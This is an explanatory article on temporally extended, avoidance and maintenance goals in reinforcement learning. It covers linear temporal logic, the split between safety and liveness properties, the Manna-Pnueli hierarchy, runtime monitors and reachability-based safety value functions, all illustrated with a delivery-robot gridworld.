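# Temporally extended, maintenance and avoidance goals in reinforcement learning

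## Goals as target states, and the goals this leaves out

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In the goal-conditioned version, one agent learns to pursue many goals and receives the current goal as an input, such as a pair of coordinates to drive to. Researchers have mostly treated a goal as a state of the world that the agent should bring about.

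Many of the things people want from a machine are temporally extended goals, meaning that whether the agent meets them depends on a sequence of states and not on any single one. For example, a warehouse robot may have to stay out of a certain aisle for as long as it runs, do two jobs in the right order, or return to a checkpoint repeatedly. An avoidance goal requires that some condition never become true. A maintenance goal requires that a condition stay true, or that the agent restore it after it stops being true.

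### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier.

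A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, which may be finite or infinite. The agent's score for a trajectory is the return, a weighted sum of its rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

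### A goal as a pair

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as a pair g = (z_g, R_g). The embedding z_g is a compact code, usually a list of numbers, that identifies the goal. The goal-achievement function R_g is a reward function that measures progress towards that goal.

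The pair (z_g, R_g) is very general, since R_g could reward almost anything, but researchers usually define it so that the goal is to reach a target state. They choose a function h that extracts some features from a state s, such as the robot's coordinates, and let z_g be the target value of those features. The reward then depends on the distance D between h(s) and z_g. A dense reward, R_g(s) = −α · D(h(s), z_g) with α a positive constant, increases as the agent gets closer to the target. A sparse reward is 1 when D(h(s), z_g) is below a small threshold ε and 0 otherwise.

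A goal-conditioned policy takes the state and the goal's embedding as input and returns an action. One neural network can then be used for a space of goals, and what it learns about one goal can help with another. Schaul and colleagues showed in 2015 that a network trained this way can generalise to goals it was not trained on.

When rewards are sparse, an agent that never reaches its target never sees a reward to learn from. The standard remedy is hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues brought into wide use with *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). They treat each goal g as a yes-or-no test f_g on a single state, and they assume a mapping m that gives, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. If the agent pursues g but ends in a state s_T that does not satisfy g, the algorithm stores the trajectory twice, once with its original goal and once with g replaced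 by m(s_T) and the rewards recomputed. The second copy records a successful attempt at a different goal. The swap is legitimate because the goal influences which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them.

Their toy example shows how much relabelling can help. The state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 on every step until the string matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so blind search is hopeless. A standard deep learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but solved it easily up to 50 bits with relabelling.

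Relabelling in this form depends on the mapping m, which takes a single state as its argument. The agent's final position is enough to determine which position it reached, but not what it avoided on the way there.

### Goals that one state can settle

Colas and colleagues list "time-extended goals", such as jumping twice, as an open challenge. They write that every reinforcement learning approach they reviewed deals with goals whose completion one can assess from any given state, and they attribute this to the Markov requirement on rewards. They mention two ways to handle time-extended goals. One is to add features to the state by hand, such as the difference between the current state and the initial one, which they consider ad hoc. The other is to give the reward function a memory, for instance with a recurrent network, which they note few people had tried.

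The survey also leaves out avoidance, though only in part. It takes its notion of a goal from the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who say a goal represents a future object that an organism is "committed to approach or avoid". Colas and colleagues quote the full phrase in the body of the text, but in the box of definitions near the front they end the quotation at "approach". They may simply have been shortening it, but the shorter version fits the distance-based rewards better, because those give the agent something to reach and nothing to avoid.

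Adding negation to target-state goals is not enough to express avoidance. One project in the survey, by Stooke and colleagues, builds goals as logical combinations of facts such as "near" or "holding", and allows these facts to be negated. But "not near the red ball" is still tested on a single state, so the agent achieves it as soon as it steps away from the ball. Avoiding the ball requires the goal "never near the red ball", which has to be tested on everything the agent does.

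According to Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, goals in most existing benchmarks are still typically target states or observations. Their own benchmark, built on the survival game Craftax, has a broader set of 512 goals, such as holding a certain amount of wood or standing beside a furnace. Many different states can satisfy the same goal, but an observer can still check each goal from a single observation. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from both failed and successful attempts, also takes goals to be desired states or observations, "in line with the majority of the literature". It does not assume that temporal-logic goals are available to the agent unless someone can first translate them into observable states, waypoints or properties of a trajectory that a rule can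 check.

Defining a goal as a target state can cause problems in practice even when the designer does want that state, because an agent can reach it without staying there. Nguimatsia-Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that models only the time of first arrival has no incentive to slow down, steady itself or stay. They address this by requiring a match with the goal over several consecutive steps.

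*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by running an established goal-reaching method, Scaling-CRL, on twelve simulated robot tasks in which a fall or an entry into a hazard ends the episode. Episodes could last up to 1,000 steps. On one open-field task, a four-legged robot spent an average of 276.8 steps at its goal with the original method and 684.0 with a corrected version. A humanoid robot on the matching task averaged 22.2 and 266.4 steps. In three of the four-legged tasks, including the open-field one, the two versions differed much less in how often the robot reached the goal at least once. With the original method, the robots were often reaching the goal and then falling over or crashing.

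Relabelling itself is part of the cause. Scaling-CRL draws its substitute goals from the part of a trajectory before the failure, and gives that part full weight however short it is. If L usable steps remain before the failure, the proper weight is 1 − γᴸ. With γ = 0.99, a robot that falls ten steps later should get a weight of about 0.10 and one that carries on for 500 steps about 0.99, but the method gives both full weight. Li and colleagues restore the missing weight, and most of the gain comes from adding an estimate of it to the score of each candidate action. Their correction depends on failure ending the episode. They say that it does not directly address harms after which the episode continues. A robot that drives through a puddle and keeps driving is one example.

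### A delivery robot with five propositions

For example, a delivery robot moves on a grid of six tiles. At each step it can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring tile, but not diagonally.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | start | parcel | empty |
| Lower row | wet floor | depot | charger |

The state consists of the robot's tile and whether a stop signal is on. A proposition is a named yes-or-no fact about a state, and this example uses five. Four depend on the robot's position. The proposition *parcel* is true when the robot is on the tile where it collects the parcel, and *depot*, *charger* and *wet* are each true when it is on the corresponding tile. The fifth, *stop*, is true while a human operator has the stop signal on.

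The robot can take two routes. The dry route runs from the start to the parcel, then to the depot, then to the charger. The wet route runs from the start over the wet floor to the depot, then up to the parcel, across the empty tile and down to the charger. If the signal is off throughout, both trajectories end in the same state.

Both routes end in the same state, so any test f_g that looks only at the final state must return the same answer for both. But the dry route avoids the wet floor and visits the parcel before the depot, while the wet route crosses the wet floor and visits them in the wrong order. Choosing a different target state, a finer distance measure or a larger embedding would not separate the two routes.

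R_g can give rewards along the way as well as at the end, so a penalty for entering the wet tile is sometimes enough to make the robot avoid it. But *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a small MDP in which no sensible size of penalty makes the avoiding policy the best one. Goals that require a particular order raise a different problem. The reward for arriving at the depot is the same whether or not the robot has already been to the parcel tile, because the state at the depot is the same in both cases. Adding a "carrying the parcel" flag to the state would solve this for this one goal, by in effect giving the robot a memory.

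### Linear temporal logic

Researchers have used linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing requirements on trajectories, to state such goals precisely. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for checking computer programs. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark suite for agents that follow LTL instructions, gives the definitions in their current form.

The link between the environment and the logic is a labelling function L, the rule or detector that says which propositions hold in a state. Applied to each state in turn, it converts a trajectory into a sequence of sets. Standard LTL is about infinite trajectories, so suppose that the robot stays on the charger forever once it arrives and that the stop signal never comes on. The dry route then becomes

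{ }, {parcel}, {depot}, {charger}, {charger}, …

and the wet route becomes

{ }, {wet}, {depot}, {parcel}, { }, {charger}, {charger}, …

Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four temporal operators. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

| Formula | Name | True at step t when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at step t + 1 |
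| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step t or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step t and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step k, no earlier than t, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including k |

A trajectory satisfies a formula when the formula is true at step 0. The only temporal operators needed are X and U. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for ¬F¬φ, because φ always holds if ¬φ is never true. φ U ψ is false if ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds at every step.

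Here are the robot's goals as formulas, with the verdict on each route.

| Goal | Formula | Dry route | Wet route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the depot | F depot | satisfied | satisfied |
| Never touch the wet floor | G ¬wet | satisfied | violated |
| Visit the parcel, and later the depot | F(parcel ∧ F depot) | satisfied | violated |
| Keep away from the depot until the parcel | ¬depot U parcel | satisfied | violated |
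| Keep off the wet floor on the way to the depot | ¬wet U depot | satisfied | violated |
| Return to the charger again and again | G F charger | satisfied | satisfied |
| Eventually stay at the charger for good | F G charger | satisfied | satisfied |
| After any stop signal, get to the charger | G(stop → F charger) | satisfied | satisfied |

Both routes satisfy F depot, the only goal in the table that simply requires reaching a state. The last formula holds trivially here because the signal never comes on.

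Writing the goals as formulas also exposes ambiguities in ordinary language. "Parcel before depot" could mean F(parcel ∧ F depot) or ¬depot U parcel. A robot that goes to the depot, then to the parcel, then back to the depot satisfies the first formula but violates the second. A robot that goes straight to the parcel and stays there satisfies only the second. A designer who wants the robot to reach the parcel first and deliver it afterwards has to specify both formulas.

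The formula ¬wet U depot forbids the robot from driving on wet floor only until it first reaches the depot. After that, it may drive through puddles. G ¬wet ∧ F depot keeps the restriction in force forever. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), which uses a version of LTL for finite trajectories, has the same pair of formulas with bombs in place of puddles. There the shorter formula can replace the longer one, but only on the assumptions that the trajectory stops at the goal and that the goal is not itself a bomb.

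The formula G F charger lets the robot leave the charger any number of times, provided it always comes back, while F G charger requires it to eventually stay there for good. Logicians call these patterns recurrence and persistence, respectively. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a method for training one policy to follow many formulas, includes both among the behaviours LTL can express.

In a stochastic environment, the same policy can produce different trajectories, so the natural measure of success is the satisfaction probability, which is the chance that the policy's trajectory satisfies the formula. Suppose the robot skids onto the wet tile with probability 0.1 whenever it drives off a tile next to it. The dry route includes two such moves, one from the start and one from the depot, so a policy that follows it satisfies G ¬wet with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent with an LTL goal looks for the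 policy with the highest satisfaction probability, whereas an ordinary agent looks for the one with the highest expected return.

### Three textbook tasks

Reinforcement learning has always had goals of these other shapes, including in some of the first exercises that students meet. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write the goals of three of these exercises as formulas. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart back and forth to balance a pole on top of it, and the formula is G up, meaning that the pole always stays up. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and the formula is F goal. In pendulum swing-up, the agent must swing a hanging pendulum upright and then hold it there, and the formula is F G up.

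Littman and colleagues had earlier sorted the same tasks in much the same way. They also included a taxi that must fetch a passenger before delivering them, a sequence goal with the same form as F(parcel ∧ F depot). Of the three control tasks, only mountain car is complete once the agent reaches the goal. In cart-pole, the pole starts upright and the agent must keep it there. In the pendulum task, the agent must swing the pendulum up and then keep it upright, so a controller that lets it fall after passing through the top has failed. The formulas also differ in what a finite stretch of behaviour can settle. One dropped pole proves that G up has failed, and one arrival proves that F goal has succeeded. No finite stretch settles the pendulum's goal, because an upright pendulum may still fall and a fallen one may still rise and stay up.

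## Safety and liveness: two kinds of requirement on a whole history

The three control tasks differ in what can be determined from a finite stretch of behaviour, and computer scientists classify temporally extended goals on much the same basis. Leslie Lamport drew the main distinction in 1977, in work on proving computer programs correct. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happen, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the now-standard definition of liveness and a matching definition of safety.

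Here, a property is any set of infinite sequences of states. A trajectory has the property if it belongs to the set. If a run ends, repeating its last state forever makes it infinite. Every LTL formula defines a property, namely the set of trajectories that satisfy it.

### The two definitions

A prefix of a trajectory is a finite piece of it that starts at the beginning. The notation σ[i] means the first i states of a trajectory σ, and αβ means the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β.

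P is a **safety property** if every trajectory that violates P has a bad prefix, meaning a prefix whose continuations all violate P. In symbols, if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σ[i]β is not in P for any β.

P is a **liveness property** if every finite sequence α can be extended to one that satisfies P. In symbols, for every α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

G ¬wet is a safety property. If the delivery robot ever touches the wet floor, the trajectory up to that step is a bad prefix, because nothing the robot does later can undo the contact. F depot is a liveness property, because however long the robot has wandered, a continuation that visits the depot would satisfy the formula.

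Unlike the bad thing, the good thing does not have to happen at an identifiable moment. In G F charger, the good thing is an endless series of visits to the charger, so no single visit completes it.

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness could be wider than theirs. If some finite history ruled out success for good, that history would be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be partly a safety property. They also consider narrower definitions, including one that requires any satisfying trajectory to still satisfy the property after any finite history is added in front of it. G(stop → F charger) does not meet this requirement. A trajectory with no stop signals and no visits to the charger satisfies the formula, but adding one step in front of it with the stop signal on produces a violation. They reject this narrower definition because answering every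 request is a typical case of something good eventually happening.

"Safety" is a technical term here and has little to do with harm. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include serving customers in the order they arrive. G(stop → F charger) is a liveness property, even though going to the charger after a stop signal could matter a great deal to the people nearby.

The definitions also ignore what the robot is physically able to do, because β can be any sequence of states. F depot is still a liveness property for a robot that has fallen down a stairwell and cannot get back up. A robot that cannot stop sliding towards a puddle produces a bad prefix for G ¬wet only when it touches the water.

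### Splitting any property into a safety part and a liveness part

Many goals are neither safety nor liveness properties. The goal ¬wet U depot is not a liveness property, because the robot can violate it by touching the wet floor before it reaches the depot, which leaves a bad prefix. It is not a safety property either, because the robot can also violate it by staying off the wet floor and never reaching the depot, which leaves no bad prefix.

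Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is nonetheless the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, give a short version of the proof that uses closure. The closure of a property P, written cl(P), contains a trajectory if each of its prefixes is also a prefix of some trajectory in P. Someone watching such a trajectory would never see anything that ruled P out.

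For example, trajectories that stay dry and reach the depot at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all satisfy ¬wet U depot. A trajectory in which the robot waits at the start forever does not, but each finite prefix of it is also a prefix of a satisfying trajectory, in which the robot waits for a long time and then reaches the depot without getting wet. The endless wait is therefore in the closure.

The safety part of P is cl(P), and the liveness part, L, is P together with everything outside cl(P). The proof has three steps.

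1. cl(P) is a safety property. If a trajectory is outside cl(P), then it has some prefix that no trajectory in P shares. Every continuation of that prefix is also outside cl(P), so the prefix is bad.
2. L is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence. If it can be continued into P, that continuation is in L. If it cannot, then all its continuations are outside cl(P), and so they are in L as well.
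3. The intersection of cl(P) and L is P. Every trajectory in P is in both. A trajectory that is in cl(P) but not in P is not in L.

For ¬wet U depot, the closure adds exactly the trajectories where the robot stays dry forever and never arrives. The safety part is therefore "not wet unless the depot comes first", or G ¬wet ∨ (¬wet U depot). F depot can serve as the liveness part. The construction in the proof gives a slightly weaker liveness property, which also holds for every trajectory that breaks the safety part, but its intersection with the safety part is the same. The dry route satisfies both parts. The wet route satisfies F depot but breaks the safety part at its first move, and a robot that stays at the start forever satisfies the safety part but not F depot.

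That last robot illustrates a common mistake in writing specifications. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe a specification for two processes that share a resource. It requires that the two never use the resource at the same time, but omits the requirement that each process eventually get its turn, so a program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies it. Manna and Pnueli suggest that designers use the types of property as a checklist and ask whether the system needs a requirement of each type.

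The split into safety and liveness is not the only one possible. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Even G ¬wet is equivalent to the conjunction of these two formulas:

- G ¬wet ∨ F G charger
- G ¬wet ∨ F G depot

A robot that has touched the wet floor can still satisfy either formula by parking forever on the right tile for that formula. It cannot satisfy both, because it cannot park on two tiles at once. So checking that each requirement on a list always remains achievable does not show that all of them remain achievable together.

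### How a deadline changes the class

Adding a deadline turns the liveness property "reach the depot" into a safety property, "reach the depot within 50 steps". The bad thing is that step 50 passes without a visit, and no later visit can undo that. LTL has no counter, so the formula is a disjunction of 51 terms, depot ∨ X depot ∨ XX depot and so on.

With the deadline, success can also be confirmed in finite time, because a visit at step 12 satisfies the requirement. Yang and colleagues call a formula *finitary* if a fixed number of steps H is always enough to tell whether it has been satisfied, as it is here. They could guarantee learning in every environment after finitely many trials only for finitary formulas.

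A deadline does not always make a goal finitary. "After any stop signal, get to the charger within 10 steps" is a safety property, since one late response violates it permanently. But no fixed H is enough, because the operator may first press the button at step one million. The deadline is useful in practice because it lets an operator catch the robot breaking the requirement. Without the deadline, the goal is G(stop → F charger), and a robot that has ignored a signal for a year has not yet violated it.

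### The hierarchy of temporal properties

The distinction between safety and liveness doesn't capture most of the differences among goals. For example, F depot and G F charger are both liveness properties, but F depot requires at least one visit to the depot, while G F charger requires infinitely many visits to the charger. Manna and Pnueli's classification separates the two. It uses a yes-or-no test on the history so far, such as "the robot has stayed dry" or "the robot is at the charger now", and classifies goals by how many prefixes of a trajectory must pass the test.

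- For a safety property, all prefixes must pass.
- For a guarantee property, at least one must pass.
- For a recurrence property, infinitely many must pass.
- For a persistence property, all but finitely many must pass.

Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation properties, and combining recurrence and persistence properties in the same way gives the reactivity properties. Every LTL formula defines a reactivity property, so reactivity is the top class in the hierarchy. The finitary properties are at the bottom. The last two columns of the table describe the particular goal in each row.

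| Class | Robot goal | Formula | Can a finite history prove failure? | Can it prove success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | Reach the depot within 50 steps | depot ∨ X depot ∨ … | yes | yes |
| Guarantee | Reach the depot | F depot | no | yes |
| Safety | Never touch the wet floor | G ¬wet | yes | no |
| Obligation | Reach the depot and never touch the wet floor | G ¬wet ∧ F depot | only by touching the wet floor | no |
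| Recurrence | Keep returning to the charger | G F charger | no | no |
| Persistence | Eventually stay at the charger for good | F G charger | no | no |
| Reactivity | If stop signals never cease, keep returning to the charger | G F stop → G F charger | no | no |

The higher classes contain the lower ones. A finitary property is both a safety and a guarantee property, and every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation property. The obligation properties are exactly those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. For example, the safety property G ¬wet is also a recurrence property, because the robot always stays dry exactly when "the robot has stayed dry so far" is true infinitely often. Negation turns safety properties into guarantee properties and recurrence properties into persistence properties, and vice versa.

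This classification does not follow the distinction between safety and liveness. For example, ¬wet U depot is a guarantee property, because once a robot reaches the depot dry, nothing that happens later can violate the requirement, but it is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

Most of the requirements that people write down are safety properties. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the temporal-logic library Spot, classifies 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. It puts each pattern in the lowest class it fits, which gives 37 in safety, 12 in recurrence, 2 each in obligation and reactivity, and 1 each in guarantee and persistence.

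Manna and Pnueli also show that a system can "respond" to an event in five senses, each in a different class. In the following examples, the event is the robot's stop signal and the response is a visit to the charger.

| Class | Formula | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | stop → F charger | Visit the charger if the signal is on at step 0, and ignore later signals if it likes |
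| Obligation | F stop → F(stop ∧ F charger) | Make at least one visit after the signal first comes on |
| Recurrence | G(stop → F charger) | Follow every signal with a visit |
| Persistence | G(stop → F G charger) | After any signal, eventually stay at the charger for good |
| Reactivity | G F stop → G F charger | Make endless visits if there are endless signals |

The reactivity formula permits the robot to ignore any finite number of signals, which makes it too weak for a stop signal. Manna and Pnueli remark that a reasonable implementation would still try to answer every request, since it cannot determine at any point whether the requests will go on forever.

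### Three senses of maintenance

"Maintain p" can mean three things, and each has its own place in the hierarchy.

- **Always true:** G p, a safety property.
- **Restored whenever lost:** G F p, a recurrence property. It is equivalent to G(¬p → F p), which requires that whenever p is false it later become true again.
- **Eventually true for good:** F G p, a persistence property.

Let p stand for ¬wet, "not on the wet floor". The wet route violates G ¬wet but satisfies F G ¬wet, because the robot crosses one puddle and then stays dry. A robot that shuttles forever between the start and the wet tile violates both G ¬wet and F G ¬wet, but it satisfies G F ¬wet, because it always leaves the puddle again. In general, G p implies F G p, which implies G F p.

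Of the three patterns, only G p is a safety property. Manolios and Trefler find that the closures of G F p and F G p each contain every possible sequence, so both are liveness properties. G F p therefore doesn't limit how long p may stay false, and a robot that spends a million steps in the puddle for each step out of it still satisfies G F ¬wet. F G p likewise allows any finite number of lapses before p becomes permanent. A designer who wants p restored promptly has to add a deadline, such as "whenever p is false, it is true again within 10 steps", which is a safety property.

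### What an observer can settle in finite time

Engineers often check a system by running a monitor alongside it, a program that reads the trajectory as it unfolds. Havelund and Peled (2023), in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, distinguish three verdicts a monitor can give. It refutes a property if no continuation of the trajectory can satisfy it, establishes the property if every continuation satisfies it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If the system violates a safety property, the monitor can always refute it eventually, but it can never refute a liveness property. Guarantee properties mirror safety properties, in that whenever the system satisfies one, the monitor can eventually establish it.

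The verdict on G F charger stays undecided forever. Whether the robot has visited the charger a thousand times or not at all, it can still succeed or fail. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix "ugly" if no verdict can ever follow it, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Every safety and guarantee property is monitorable in this sense, and Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) proved that every obligation property is too.

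A monitorable property may never get a verdict. For example, G ¬wet ∨ F charger requires the robot either to stay dry forever or to visit the charger at some point. If the robot stays dry and never visits the charger, the monitor remains undecided, although a visit could settle the question at any moment. The standard monitor is also undecided about a robot that has been in the puddle but has not yet visited the charger. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2011), in *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, object to giving both robots the same answer. They prefer a monitor that reports the property as currently true for the first robot and currently false for the second, which tells an operator more.

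Monitoring can also give useful partial verdicts on some properties in higher classes of the hierarchy. For example, no finite history can establish the recurrence property G ¬wet ∧ G F charger, but one step onto the wet floor refutes it. An operator who monitors this property will therefore detect any step onto the wet floor, but can't detect that the robot has stopped returning to the charger.

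The same asymmetry affects what an outside overseer can enforce. Falcone and colleagues describe earlier work by Schneider, whose monitors watch a program and halt it when it is about to deviate from the specification. These monitors can enforce safety properties but not F depot, since stopping a robot does not deliver the parcel. Ligatti and colleagues later enforced a larger class, including some liveness properties, by also letting the monitor withhold actions and insert them later.

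### Invariants and falling measures

Proving that a policy satisfies a goal also works differently for safety and liveness. Suppose the robot's moves always succeed, and it drives from the start to the parcel tile, then forever repeats a loop across the empty tile to the charger, on to the depot, and back to the parcel tile.

To prove G ¬wet, it is enough to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every action preserves. Here the invariant is "the robot is on one of the five dry tiles". The robot starts on one of them, and each of the policy's five moves ends on another, so by induction it never touches the wet floor. This proof only requires checking single steps, however long the robot runs. Often the invariant has to be stronger than the goal. For example, a robot that needs several steps to brake may be on a dry tile but moving too fast to avoid the puddle, so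 the invariant would also have to limit its speed near the puddle.

This invariant does not prove G F charger, because it also holds for a robot that never leaves the start. A proof of progress needs a measure of the distance to the good thing, with values that cannot decrease forever, such as the natural numbers. For this policy, the proof can use the number of moves left before the robot reaches the charger.

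| Tile | start | depot | parcel | empty | charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves left | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every move from a tile other than the charger lowers the number by one, so the robot reaches the charger within three moves. When it leaves, the number goes back up to 3 and starts falling again, so the visits never end. If the robot stays parked at the start, the number stays at 3 and the proof correctly fails.

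Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, gave a formal basis for the connection between the type of property and the type of proof. They represent a property as an automaton, a finite set of memory states that the system's behaviour updates step by step. A trajectory fails if it produces an observation for which the automaton has no next memory state, or if it leaves the automaton forever in memory states that amount to "still waiting". An invariant rules out the first failure, and a falling measure rules out the second. Automata for safety properties have no waiting states, so an invariant is always enough. Proofs of liveness need the measure and usually also an invariant to establish which situations can arise. The theorem covers properties such as G F charger but not F G charger, which requires a more general kind of automaton.

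An agent that learns by trial and error needs a counterpart to each argument, namely a set of states it can stay in and an estimate of how far it still has to go. Chance affects safety and liveness differently. Suppose that, as before, the robot has a 0.1 probability of skidding onto the wet floor each time it moves off a tile next to it, and that it drives back to its loop after a skid. Each lap includes one such move, from the depot to the parcel tile. The chance of completing 50 laps without a skid is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and over an endless run the probability of satisfying G ¬wet is zero. The skids only delay the robot's visits to the charger, so it still satisfies G F charger with probability 1.

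## Avoidance and maintenance: keeping a condition true

The invariant in the last proof was a set of tiles on which a known policy keeps the delivery robot dry. A learning agent has to find such a set itself. It needs foresight, because a violation can become unavoidable well before it happens. It also needs to explore cautiously, because an agent that learns purely by trial and error discovers which actions are dangerous by taking them, and it cannot later undo the violation of a safety property.

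### States that are already lost

Suppose a robot drives along a line of cells towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and it crashes when d reaches 0. At each step, it first changes its speed by at most one unit, within the range 0 to 3, and then moves that many cells or until it hits the wall. If it brakes as hard as it can from speed 3, it moves 2 cells, then 1 cell, and then stops. At speed 3 and distance 3, it is therefore certain to crash, even though it has not hit anything yet. From distance 4, it can stop one cell short of the wall.

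| Speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells needed to stop, v(v − 1)/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Smallest distance from which it can avoid the wall | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) distinguish safe states, which satisfy the constraint now, from feasible states, from which some policy can keep it satisfied forever. The feasible states form the largest **feasible set**, which control theorists call the viability kernel. For the braking robot, these are the states with d greater than v(v − 1)/2. Each policy also has its own feasible set, which may be smaller. For example, a policy that always brakes one step late crashes from some states where braking on time would have avoided the crash.

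The feasible set depends on what the robot can physically do, unlike the definition of a bad prefix. At distance 3 and speed 3, the robot is already outside the feasible set, but it produces a bad prefix for "never crash" only when it hits the wall.

### The safety Bellman equation

To compute the feasible set, the designer chooses a safety signal h(s), a number that is zero or negative when the constraint is satisfied and positive when it is violated. For the braking robot, let h = 1 − d, which is 0 in the last cell before the wall and 1 at the wall itself. An ordinary value function adds up future rewards. The safety value of a policy π is instead the worst signal that the robot will ever encounter if it starts in s and follows π. If the environment is deterministic, splitting off the first term gives a recursion:

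V^π(s₀) = max{h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …} = max{h(s₀), V^π(s₁)}

The best policy makes the worst signal as small as possible. The current signal h(s) doesn't depend on the next action, so the minimum over actions applies only to the second term. With s′ for the state that follows s under action a, this gives the **safety Bellman equation**:

V*(s) = max{h(s), minₐ V*(s′)}

The feasible set consists of the states where V*(s) ≤ 0. Because V* takes a maximum over time, good behaviour before or after a crash cannot offset it, whereas in an ordinary return a large enough reward can.

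Here is the calculation for the robot at distance 3 and speed 3, which brakes as hard as it can.

| Step | Distance | Speed | Signal h now | Safety value V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The signal is still negative at step 0, but the value is already positive.

Choosing the action with the lowest V*(s′) in every state gives the safest policy, but that policy is rarely useful, because a robot can stay safe by never moving. Yu and colleagues point out that the agent must take the safest action only on the boundary of the feasible set. Inside the set, away from the boundary, it can pursue its task.

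The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) notes that when the policy or dynamics are random, the expected worst violation is of little use for a hard constraint, because most states carry some chance of a violation. A better quantity is the probability φ(s) of ever violating the constraint. It equals 1 in a state that violates the constraint, and elsewhere the smallest expected value of φ(s′) over the available actions, where s′ is the next state. For a fixed policy, the same recursion without the minimum gives that policy's risk. The delivery robot could skid twice on the dry route, so its risk there is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

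### Why learners discount a maximum

The safety Bellman equation is a flawed learning target because it has many wrong solutions. Suppose the learner initially estimates the value of every state as 10. The signal h(s) never exceeds 1, so max{h(s), 10} is 10 in every state. The estimates therefore satisfy the equation, and further updates will not correct them.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version that removes these false solutions:

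V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), minₐ V(s′)}

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Each update now mixes in some of the true signal, so an estimate of 10 in every state shrinks. The update is a contraction, meaning it multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point.

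For γ below 1, however, the answer is slightly wrong, and the error can make an unsafe state appear safe. For the braking robot at distance 3 and speed 3, the discounted value is −2(1 − γ) + γ². At γ = 0.9 this is 0.61, which correctly marks the state as lost. At γ = 0.7 it is −0.11, so the robot would count as safe when it is about to crash. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but this also weakens the contraction that made learning stable.

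El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the error by applying the discount to the signal itself. Multiplying a number by a positive factor can't change its sign, so the boundary between the two kinds of state stays exact. They prove that the resulting update is still a contraction. Their proof is for reaching a target in continuous time, and they note that the argument for avoiding a region is analogous. A discrete version for the braking robot, V(s) = max{h(s), γ minₐ V(s′)}, gives the lost state a value of γ², which is positive for every γ. But this version discards the safety margin, because over an endless run the discount shrinks every negative signal towards 0. A robot parked 100 cells from the wall gets the same value as one that only just stopped in time.

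### From grids to humanoid robots

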